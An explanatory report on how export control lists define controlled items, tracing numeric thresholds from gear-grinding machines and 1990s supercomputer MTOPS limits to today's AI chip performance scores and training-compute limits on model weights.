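# Functional Definitions and Technical Thresholds in Export Controls on AI

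## How a control list decides what is controlled

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Apart from weapons, their main target is dual-use items, which The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) defines as civilian products that can also serve military purposes. For example, a machine that grinds gears for ferries can also grind them for frigates. Governments publish control lists in which each entry describes one kind of product, and the wording of an entry determines whether a sale needs a licence. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the United States has intermittently widened its controls on the computing chips that Chinese companies need to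 develop advanced AI since October 2022. It added an entry for AI models themselves in January 2025 and deleted it in November 2026.

In the doctoral thesis *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, Evans (2009) named three assumptions behind international cooperation on these controls: that governments can know whom to aim them at, control the transfer, and define the items. The last assumption holds fairly well for machine tools but is doubtful for AI models. The assumption about transfer is also doubtful for AI models, because people can use a model on a distant server without receiving a copy.

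### From product to licence

US controls on dual-use items rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, the act authorises the President to regulate exports and directs him to do so mainly through the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the Export Administration Regulations and keeps the Commerce Control List. The "items" on the list are commodities, software and "technology", meaning here technical know-how such as the drawings and process notes for making a machine.

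The first step, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, is to check whether the regulations apply to the product at all. Some things, such as published information, are excluded. The exporter then looks for an entry that covers the product. Every entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and BIS's *Classify your item* offers three ways to find the right one: ask the manufacturer, work it out oneself, or request an official classification. A company's own engineers and lawyers therefore usually classify its product before any official has looked at it. A product that falls under the regulations but matches no entry is labelled EAR99. It can usually be exported without a licence, unless the destination is restricted or a catch-all control applies, meaning a licence requirement that depends on the end use or the end user.

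The exporter can use the number to look up why the government controls the item and for which countries. An older BIS guide sorts exports into those that need a written licence, those that qualify for a licence exception (a standing permission that needs no written approval), and those that need no licence.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* mentions imprisonment, fines and the loss of export privileges as penalties for breaking US controls. Even an honest misreading can lead to an administrative fine, so a vague entry does damage even if BIS never brings a case under it. A cautious firm applies for licences it does not need or drops the sale, while a bolder competitor decides the entry does not cover its product and ships without a licence.

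### One entry, line by line

Entry 2B003 covers a type of gear-finishing machine and is short enough to read in full. The wording here follows *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the government's online edition, as of August 2026.

| Part of the entry | What the exporter learns from it |
|---|---|
| 2B003 | Category 2 is materials processing; group B is test, inspection and production equipment; 003 is the individual entry. |
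| "Numerically controlled" machine tools | A computer program steers the tool. A hand-guided machine is outside. |
| "Specially designed" for finishing hardened gears | The machine's design matters as well as its output. The quotation marks signal a term with its own legal definition. "Hardened" means at least 40 on the Rockwell C hardness scale. |
| Reasons for control: NS, AT | National security and anti-terrorism. For each reason the exporter checks a country chart to see whether the destination needs a licence. |
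| LVS: $5,000 | A licence exception may cover shipments up to this value. |
| a. Pitch diameter exceeding 1,250 mm | The gears are more than about 1.25 metres across, measured at the circle where the teeth mesh. |
| b. Face width of 15% of pitch diameter or larger | The gears are also thick: nearly 19 centimetres at the smallest diameter covered. |
| c. Finished quality of AGMA 14 or better | AGMA is an American gear-makers' grading scale. The entry also gives the equivalent international grade. |

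The entry covers a machine only if it meets all the lettered conditions. A machine that finishes gears to a very high standard, but only up to 1,200 mm across, is not covered, and neither is one that finishes very large gears to an ordinary standard. The entry describes a kind of machine that few ordinary workshops would own, and does not mention warships.

Other entries on the list work differently. Entry 2B232 is a single line about gun systems "capable of accelerating projectiles to 1.5 km/s or greater". It covers propellant, gas, coil and electromagnetic types, so how the gun works hardly matters. Entry 2B001, on general machine tools, runs for pages, partly because a numerical limit needs a reliable method of measurement. For lathes with short travel, the limit is a positioning repeatability (how closely the tool returns to the same spot) of 0.9 micrometres or better. The notes tie that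 figure to a published test, ISO 230-2:2014. Instead of testing every machine, a builder may measure five of a model and state the average. If an uncontrolled model comes within 0.7 micrometres of the limit, the builder should reconfirm the figure every eighteen months.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Much of the American list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states, formed in 1996, that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use items. This is why an American entry often has the same number as its European counterpart. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) names 42 participants, including the United States, Russia, India, Japan and most of the European Union, but not China. According to the WTO, the group decides by consensus and its decisions are only politically binding. Each state applies the lists through its own law,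 on its own schedule.

Consensus has become harder to reach. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a survey by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the lists, and that a growing number of states, along with the EU, adopted controls on those items anyway. The EU's September 2026 update added some advanced computing chips, among many other items. One government's definition of AI may well spread in this way, as other governments copy it, and exporters will then have to apply it under legal systems it was not written for.

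### Goods, know-how and remote access

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* counts any shipment or transmission out of the United States as an export, including an email. It also counts giving technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Under *§ 734.15 Release*, this can happen through a conversation, or through letting a foreign visitor inspect equipment if the inspection reveals the know-how.

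A user abroad can obtain an AI model's weights or use the model remotely. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy, alter and run the model without further contact with the company that made it. With remote access, the customer types a request, the company's servers run the model, and only the answer crosses the border.

For years BIS held that letting someone use computing resources remotely did not export those resources. In a January 2009 opinion on rented computing power, quoted by the software industry group BSA (2023), BIS reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". According to DeButts (2014), a 2011 opinion added that a foreign technician who maintains the servers does not thereby receive a deemed export of the customers' data. DeButts also reports that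 BIS concluded in November 2014 that letting someone use controlled software only in the cloud does not export that software to the user. On this reasoning, the owner of a listed model would need a licence to send the weights abroad but not to let foreigners use the model online.

An AI model's answers are a harder case. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* notes that in the 2009 opinion the provider was not the exporter of technology that a customer created on rented machines and then downloaded. The customer supplied the expertise in that case, but much of the expertise in a model's answers may come from the provider's system, so the opinion's reasoning does not clearly apply to them.

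The same reading left a gap in the chip controls. McQue (2026) reported in NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Chinese companies could use advanced chips remotely although American rules barred their physical sale to China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, addresses this without calling remote access an export. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will provide a significant volume of computing to companies based in, or owned from, Macau or a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a speed rating added up over all the chips in one data centre or several linked ones. A data centre that later starts serving such customers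 also needs a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It still controls hardware, but whether a licence is needed depends on the service that someone will run on that hardware.

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a BIS rule of January 2025, added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The control's entry, 4E091, was in category 4 (computers) and group E (technology), so the law treated the weights as know-how. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the rule of November 2026 removed the entry. Since then the American list has had no entry written for model weights.

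### Make-up, performance, capability and use

Drafters can describe a product by its technical make-up, meaning what it consists of and how it was made. They can also set a level of performance, which is a measured result on a stated test. Capability is broader and covers the tasks the product can accomplish, possibly in conditions no test has reproduced. Use is what a particular buyer does with it. Everyday talk about "powerful" technology mixes these four, which does little harm in the case of a gear-grinding machine. The machine's size, rigidity and control system largely determine how accurate its gears will be, their size and accuracy show fairly closely which gearboxes it can serve, and nobody buys it for anything except finishing gears. The description leaves open only whether the gearboxes will go into a ferry or a frigate.

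Three invented models show how far the four can drift apart in AI.

| Invented model | Training compute | What it does | How people get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3×10^26 operations | General assistant; also finds flaws in software, though its maker did not build it for that | Over the internet only |
| Model B | 10^25 operations, partly on text that Model A produced | General assistant; nearly matches A, a year later | Anyone can download the weights |
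| Model C | 10^24 operations | Small biology model that designs proteins | The maker gives the weights to selected researchers only |

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is a fact about a model's make-up. A took thirty times as much compute as B, yet the two perform almost equally well, because B's developer could learn from A's answers and had another year of better methods to draw on. Performance is also a loose guide to capability. A high score on general knowledge tests does not show whether A can break into a bank's software, and a poor score on a hacking test may mean only that the testers gave up early or left the model without the right tools. The link between capability and use is weaker still. A customer who wants to repair flaws in their own code and one who wants to exploit flaws in someone else's may send A requests that look the same. C was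 trained with a three-hundredth of A's compute and would do badly on any test of general ability. Its one narrow skill might still matter to a drafter worried about biological weapons, though most of the researchers who have C want it for enzymes or drugs.

A general-purpose model's capabilities can differ from what its maker designed it to do. A machine tool is built to a specification, but a model's maker trains it on a vast range of material without choosing each task, and often learns what it can do only afterwards. Users then change what it can do with further training, software tools or better instructions.

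### What a good definition has to do

Wassenaar members already follow criteria when they choose items. The wiki article *Wassenaar Arrangement* lists them, and they include whether the item is available from countries outside the group, whether states can control its export effectively, and whether they can give it a "clear and objective specification". For definitions of AI it helps to be more exact about what makes a specification good. Four standards cover most of what goes wrong:

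1. An exporter can apply the definition in advance, from facts it has or can get before the sale.
2. The definition covers what matters and little else. Overbreadth, the fault of catching much that the drafters had no reason to control, is the commoner failure, but a definition can also miss its target.
3. It is hard to design around: a maker cannot escape it with a cheap change that leaves the dangerous ability intact.
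4. It still fits after the technology improves.

Entry 2B003 does well on the first, since a builder knows what gears its machine can take and can grade the results. It seems to do well on the second. The third is less secure, because a builder could offer a machine that stops at 1,240 mm, although a customer who needs a larger gear gains nothing from it. The fourth has caused little trouble because gear grinding improves slowly. Where products change faster, members have to revise the lists by hand. In December 2025 they dropped entries on certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that they no longer thought militarily significant. They agree on such changes at a plenary meeting held once a year, and Model B took about a year to catch up with Model A.

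## Numeric limits on computers and chips

In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to define a supercomputer as a computer capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second, which makers could export only under security safeguards. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) reports that by 2004 most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 million and 12,000 million. Computers improve far faster than gear-grinding machines, so officials have had to keep raising the threshold or let it restrict ordinary office computers.

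A technical threshold is a measured value above which an item needs a licence. For computers, that value is speed, a proxy for the risk that a rival state will use the machine to simulate nuclear warheads, break codes or track submarines. An engineer can work out a machine's speed before the sale, but not what the buyer will do with it. The proxy works only if the danger increases with speed. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) pointed out in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study funded by the US government, that the computer controls assumed that speed is the property that matters most for weapons work and that one figure can express it. Drafters later made similar assumptions about the length of encryption keys and the amount of computation used to train an AI model.

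### From a list of machines to a number

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled the export of nearly every computer to communist countries. Personal computers made this impractical, because manufacturers around the world were producing them by the million, and in January 1985 the Commerce Department lifted controls on the first group of them, including the IBM PC-XT. Supercomputers were easier to track, since few firms made them and few customers could afford them. Under a 1984 agreement, the American and Japanese governments used a list of the ten or so fastest machines for seven years, adding a new model once it passed 100 million floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts) per second.

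The United States and Japan never published the terms of their 1980s agreement on supercomputer exports, and manufacturers came to see licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1988 the Commerce Department proposed publicly defining a supercomputer as one that could perform 160 million floating-point operations per second, the peak speed of the Cray-1. The two countries' 1991 agreement replaced the list of named machines with a threshold of 195, measured in a new unit, millions of theoretical operations per second.

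The unit was MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Engineers could calculate it without running a program, from how fast the computing elements worked, how many bits long their numbers were and, to a lesser extent, how quickly data moved inside the machine. The same scale covered desktops and Cray supercomputers.

| Date | Limit | Sales it governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Supercomputers from the US and Japan, with safeguards that varied by country |
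| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | The same; the US had wanted 2,000 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | "Tier 3": 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Tier 3, all buyers; the civilian limit had by then reached 20,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3 |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | Tier 3 |

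The country tiers date from 1996. Tier 1, mainly western Europe and Japan, needed no licence, and tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing. Tier 2 had higher limits than tier 3. *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), from the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS), set them at 45,000 and 28,000 respectively. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise in the limit.

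### Clusters and the new formula

Buyers could get round the limit without smuggling by linking many ordinary computers, each within the limit, into a cluster that shared one calculation. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) reported that builders using readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for China and Russia was 28,000. One cluster was in a research centre in India. GAO found that none of the three other ways to measure a computer that a Commerce advisory committee had looked at would solve the problem.

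Officials disagreed about how well a cluster could substitute for a single powerful machine. Staff at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build a cluster but that running it was harder. Without a vendor's software, the operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. A Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a single powerful machine, while the State Department thought clustering had already made effective control impossible. GAO cited clusters in 2000 as proof that the controls were ineffective, but in 2002 it objected that a higher limit would let countries buy machines they had struggled to build. These two positions are consistent if a cluster is a worse but usable substitute, because a limit on single machines then adds time and labour to a rival's work without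 stopping it.

MTOPS was also flawed because it overstated the scientific performance of computers with cheap processors by as much as a factor of two, according to BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). Makers of these processors had added fast operations on short numbers to handle sound and pictures, and the formula had to count them.

The replacement, which Wassenaar members had agreed in December 2005, is "adjusted peak performance", measured in weighted teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second). It is the peak rate for 64-bit numbers, multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and officials worried most about special-order supercomputers that used them. A machine with non-vector processors therefore reached the limit of 0.75 at a peak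 of 2.5 teraflops, and a vector machine at about 0.83. BIS called the 0.3 a rough approximation of how the two kinds compared on a range of real programs.

The new formula separated special-order machines from off-the-shelf ones better than MTOPS had, but it did not bring clusters under control. BIS used the published ranking of the world's 500 fastest computers to choose a threshold that decontrolled the performance Chinese builders had already achieved with ordinary parts. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) examined the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002 and found that all but one could go to China, India or Russia without a licence under the new threshold. The agencies could not show GAO why they had picked 0.75 over the other levels they considered.

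BIS raised the limit in the new unit to match a December 2009 Wassenaar decision, and raised it again in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), in a 2014 rule and in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

### The two-bound method

The Stanford study proposed a repeatable method for choosing the limit. It starts with a lower bound, the level of performance whose spread cannot be controlled. This is the speed of the fastest machine that is practically impossible to track, or of the fastest one that countries of concern already have from other sources, whichever is higher. Machines are harder to track when they are small, cheap and sold by the thousand through dealers, or when owners can add processors without the maker's help. A limit below this bound burdens exporters without preventing anyone from getting the machines.

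The upper bound comes from the work the government wants to hinder. Goodman and colleagues asked the people who did such work for the smallest machine that could usefully do each job. A code-breaker might need to find a key within 24 hours, because a key found later has less value, and that deadline sets the minimum speed. The upper bound is the performance needed for the least demanding job that requires more than the lower bound, because any higher limit would free the machine needed for that job from controls.

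A control is sound only while the lower bound stays below the upper one, and the two tend to converge. The lower bound rises with every new generation of mass-market machines. The upper bound depends on the computing power that military jobs require, which never rises for a given job and usually falls as programmers find better methods. The gap lasts only if new military jobs that need still faster machines keep appearing.

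In mid-1995 the study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of research and development applications started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. Both groups were above the lower bound, but the study expected that bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. It recommended recalculating both bounds at least once a year.

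The civilian limit of 7,000 that the government set for tier 3 in 1996 fits this analysis. The military limit of 2,000 does not, because it is below the level the study had called uncontrollable. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) reports that officials could not explain that limit. The revision reduced the number of computer export licences Commerce issued from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. In the same period, sellers illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

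GAO thought the evidence for the method was weak. The study described only vaguely what makes a computer hard to control, putting the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult anywhere from 200 to several thousand. It also did not assess what countries of concern could do with fast computers, because the government had not collected the data.

Much of the dispute was over which source of supply mattered, foreign suppliers or resold American machines. The Export Administration Act of 1979 included a test of foreign availability. In GAO's summary, goods met the test if controlled destinations could get them without restriction from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality to make the controls ineffective. By this test, computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not readily available to tier 3 countries, because American subsidiaries dominated the foreign market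 and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. The Stanford study was concerned instead with American machines resold after a couple of years, when the maker no longer knows where they are. In 1998 the Bureau of Export Administration announced that the study's forecast of wide commercial availability above 2,000 MTOPS had proved correct. The announcement supports the forecast about the market but does not show how easily a weapons laboratory in a controlled country could buy such a machine.

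Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998), in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, repeated the assessment and judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found many military uses for fast computers but had trouble finding one that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that enforceable limits on computing would severely delay.

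From the start, the limits had been too high to cover some important uses. In 1998 an Energy Department study found that India and Pakistan might make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS in their nuclear programmes after their weapons tests that May. Those speeds were below even the 1995 lower bound. In 2001, when the export limit was 85,000 MTOPS, the department's nuclear security agency concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's warhead designers.

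By then the government was following only the lower bound. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS on the market and on what it believed it could control. Machines at or below that speed met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. The estimate of the lower bound was also poor. The President's report to Congress named ten companies that would make machines of about 190,000 MTOPS widely available by early 2002, but when GAO checked in May, only Unisys was making one. Officials had taken the forecast from the computer industry, which had asked for the higher limit, and had not done a foreign availability study.

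### Limits on AI chips

In October 2022 BIS added a new entry, 3A090, covering chips with both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a data-transfer rate to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The transfer rate mattered because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip can usually do about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so its score is about the same for both. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit. The 2006 formula for computers would have suited AI chips poorly. It ignores operations on short numbers, which had distorted a measure of scientific computing, but AI chips do most of their work on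 short numbers.

Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It later slowed the links of the faster H100 in much the same way and sold it as the H800. Both chips kept their full processing speed, and neither needed a licence.

BIS dropped the transfer condition in October 2023, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under control. The score is now called total processing performance. BIS also added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score as low as 1,600 needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more. Without this limit, a maker could avoid the control by splitting a large chip into smaller ones and selling them together. The A100 has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.04. Half an A100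 would score 2,496, which is under 4,800, but it would have the same density, so the entry would still cover it.

A lower band of controls began at a total processing performance of 2,400 for chips of moderate density. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, scored 2,368. Total processing performance does not measure memory, and the H20 had faster memory than the H100. Faster memory helps a chip answer users' requests, because the chip must keep fetching the model's weights. In April 2025 the government wrote to Nvidia to require a licence for the H20 despite its score.

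| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | Total processing performance (× 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 20,800 |

The H200 scores more than three times the 4,800 limit, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. But on 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the administration would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. BIS implemented this in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Exporters still need a licence, but officials now review applications case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and has memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They still presume denial for most other chips under the entry,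 according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

The 4,800 limit determines whether a seller must apply, while the 21,000 limit determines how officials treat the application. It is hard to see a military concern behind 21,000, which is 1% above the performance of the faster of the two products the President had named. Officials did something similar in August 2000, when they chose 28,000 MTOPS because they expected a 26,000-MTOPS machine to be widely available within months. But they justified that limit by arguing that nobody could control the machines below it. That argument is harder to make for the H200, which comes from one company that knows its large customers.

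The two-bound method is hard to apply to these chips. The lower bound would be the best chip that Chinese firms can make, or can get despite the controls. But no AI application has a minimum requirement for a single chip, because developers always use many together. A limit per chip mostly determines how many chips a buyer needs and what they cost to run, which can still matter. *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, argues that Chinese firms would probably have built powerful models much sooner with full access to the best American chips. It quotes the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said that chip bans were a bigger problem for his company than money. He had an interest in saying so, though it was also an awkward admission for a company to make.

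### Certainty, evasion and age

The best argument for a numeric limit is that sellers can apply it themselves. Anyone with a data sheet and the formula can calculate that an A100 scores 4,992, and a competitor or customs officer will get the same result. Manufacturers had no such certainty under the unpublished list of the 1980s. But the formula has to be simple. By 2006 BIS itself described the MTOPS calculation as difficult, and a 1997 meeting sponsored by the Defense Department found that the real performance of delivered machines varied by a factor of two from the calculated figure.

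Officials often updated numeric limits late, although these are supposed to be easy to amend because only one figure needs to change. Goodman and colleagues observed that the government tended to put off reviews until industry applied enough pressure. From 1998 the President also had to justify each increase to Congress. When he raised the limit to 190,000 in 2002 without waiting for the other Wassenaar members, their limit stayed at 28,000. This gave American exporters an advantage and, in the State Department's view, made agreement on other controls harder.

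BIS admitted in 2006 that it had repeatedly overlooked a 500 MTOPS threshold in one section of the regulations while raising the others. The separate anti-terrorism controls still began at 6 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 386, a 1980s processor.

Chips designed to fit under a limit are lawful, and their existence does not always mean that the limit has failed. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's rated processing speed, so a Chinese buyer who wants the same total needs more than six times as many chips, plus the space and electricity to run them. Nvidia cut the A800's link speed by a third but left its processing speed unchanged. Chipmakers will cut the property that their customers miss least, so drafters have to guess in advance which one that is, and BIS took a year to correct its first guess.

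Counting the computing power of a whole installation would make this kind of redesign less useful and would also deal with clusters. The November 2026 rule on remote access partly does this by setting a limit of 12 million units, equal to about 760 H200s or 5,000 H20s. But to work out the total, an exporter has to know what else the data centre contains and whom it will serve, which a data sheet does not show.

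## Training compute as a limit for AI models

Training compute is the total amount of computation used to train a model, whereas a chip's performance score measures speed. A developer can reach the same total with many chips in a month or fewer chips in a year, so a limit on training compute applies to the finished model regardless of the hardware used to train it. The United States and the European Union both adopted such limits between 2023 and 2025, and China's draft export list of October 2026 also uses one.

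### Counting the operations

BIS's January 2025 rule, which created entry 4E091 for model weights, included a worked example of how to count training operations. The example uses the simplest case, a single layer that connects I input values to O output values through N = I × O weights. To process one piece of training data, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2N operations. Working back through the layer to determine how to adjust the weights takes another 4N. The total is 6N operations for each piece of data, or 6ND for D pieces.

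The same arithmetic gives a good estimate for large language models if D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Meta reported 3.8×10^25 operations for Llama 3.1-405B, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). Dividing that by six times the model's 405 billion weights gives about 15.6 trillion tokens, the amount Meta said it used.

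BIS counted the compute used for any further training after the main run, such as fine-tuning (a short period of extra training on narrower material), but not the compute used to collect and clean the data. Operations on short and long numbers counted equally, whereas the score for chips multiplies speed by the length of the numbers.

### Why regulators chose it

Developers fix a "compute budget" before they start training, so they know then whether the model will exceed a limit, whereas they can't get test scores until they have a model to test. BIS also relied on research showing that, for a given model design, more compute is associated with better performance. It called compute a "reasonable proxy" and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

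Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how much better. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into one scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-4 stands at 1.60 and its GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F in this way:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from adding compute, and b is the quality of the training algorithms and data. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. Training with ten times as much compute therefore adds about 0.39 to a model's score if the algorithms and data stay the same. The best models gained 0.55 a year, so a tenfold increase in compute adds roughly as much as eight months of the field's progress.

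Compute also appealed to regulators for practical reasons. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists four: it can be measured, outsiders can detect it, governments can deny access to it, and few companies make the chips. But the paper also notes that companies do not always disclose or even track the exact figure. Detection may also get harder. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulated a training run spread over many sites, each too small to count under a proposed monitoring scheme. About 100 such sites could match the compute used to train GPT-4, and 625 could match that used for Llama 3.1-405B.

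### Entry 4E091

The entry covered "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations'". "Parameters" meant any values the model learned in training, which in practice are its weights. Exporting them to any country required a licence. Officials would presume denial except for 18 listed US partners, and a licence exception was available for many transfers to companies from those places. The entry also covered weights that foreign developers trained abroad on chips subject to US export controls. It did not restrict online access to a model, and it excluded models with published weights.

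BIS's reasons for choosing 10^26 resemble the two bounds of the 1995 Stanford study on computers. Models below 10^26 were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have been ineffective. Government experts agreed that the next generation of models, above that level, would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security. The argument about availability rested on verifiable facts, while the argument about danger relied on a forecast and did not identify a minimum requirement for any particular job.

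A developer might try to stay under the limit through distillation, which means training on text written by a stronger model. Under a BIS rule, if more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished text from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on writing that text. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it as well. For example, Model B used 10^25 operations of its own. If 9% of them used text from Model A, B's count would stay at 10^25, but at 11% it would exceed 3.1×10^26, because all of A's training operations would be added. (B's published weights would have kept it out of the entry in any case.) B's developer buys answers from A over the internet and probably does not know how many operations A's training took.

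A developer can also stay well below 10% unintentionally. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so fine-tuning on another model's answers can make a large difference without triggering the rule.

Models built on an open-weight model had a separate allowance. A company could add up to 2.5×10^25 operations of its own, or 25% of a reference number that could rise over time, whichever was higher. (The rule's preamble gave 2×10^25, but the legal text is binding.) The allowance was generous, since 2.5×10^25 operations is about two-thirds of the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B.

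BIS added the reference number to try to keep the limit up to date. The preamble said BIS would not control closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there would be no reason to steal them. The entry's notes, however, excluded a closed model only if its training took fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model on widely used tests. The two conditions differ when the open-weight model was trained efficiently. Suppose the developer of the best open-weight model, B, publishes methods that let anyone match it with about 10^25 operations. The exclusion then frees only closed models below 10^25, which the entry never covered. A closed model that is weaker than B but took 2×10^26 operations still needs a licence.

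The January 2025 rule was never tested in practice. Exporters were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, calling its policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) found that the rule nevertheless remained legally in effect, and that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. BIS did not formally rescind the January 2025 rule until November 2026, so the 10^26 limit was in American export law for 22 months without any exporter having to meet it.

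### Other legal limits

Governments have attached different consequences to the same kind of number.

| Rule | Limit in operations | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023, revoked January 2025) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports to the government |
| Entry 4E091 | 10^26 | The exporter needs a licence to send the weights abroad |
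| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | The law presumes a "systemic risk", and the developer has extra duties |
| US outbound-investment rule (in effect from January 2025) | Above 10^25; above 10^24 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Americans may not invest in the Chinese developer |
| The same | Above 10^23 | The American investor must notify the Treasury |

The European limit is a presumption, so a developer can argue that its model does not pose the risk. The European Commission can also designate a model below the limit and can change the number. A seller cannot make the same argument under an export entry, which covers any model that meets its description. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that compute thresholds such as the EU's and the executive order's determine what developers must do but hardly address who may obtain a model's abilities. Entry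 4E091 did control access, but only to the weights.

The investment rule is the only one of the four that combines several compute limits with a test of purpose. Regardless of training compute, it bans American investment in Chinese AI systems meant for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, and requires at least a notification for investment in systems meant for cybersecurity or for controlling robots. The compute limits cover systems with no such declared purpose. The limit is lower for biological data because a narrow model needs far less compute to become good at its one task, so a single limit for every field would be too high for biology or too low for general assistants.

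### How fast the limit ages

A fixed limit becomes less meaningful as developers find ways to get the same ability from less compute, which increases b in Ho and colleagues' formula. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 operations to train and GPT-5 took 6.6×10^25, about three times as many. At a k of 0.168, the extra compute accounts for 0.19 of the 1.05 points between them, and the rest, over four-fifths, came from better methods and data. GPT-5 appeared three months after Commerce dropped the January 2025 rule. On Epoch AI's estimate it was below 10^26, so the entry written for the most advanced models would not have covered it unless BIS's rule on text from other models had raised the count.

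Researchers disagree about how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. Policy papers usually repeat a figure of about threefold a year, which comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrived at about threefold by measuring how quickly the price of running a model of fixed quality fell. It compared only open models, so that competition between sellers would not distort the result, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. Because this measures efficiency in use, not in training, the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

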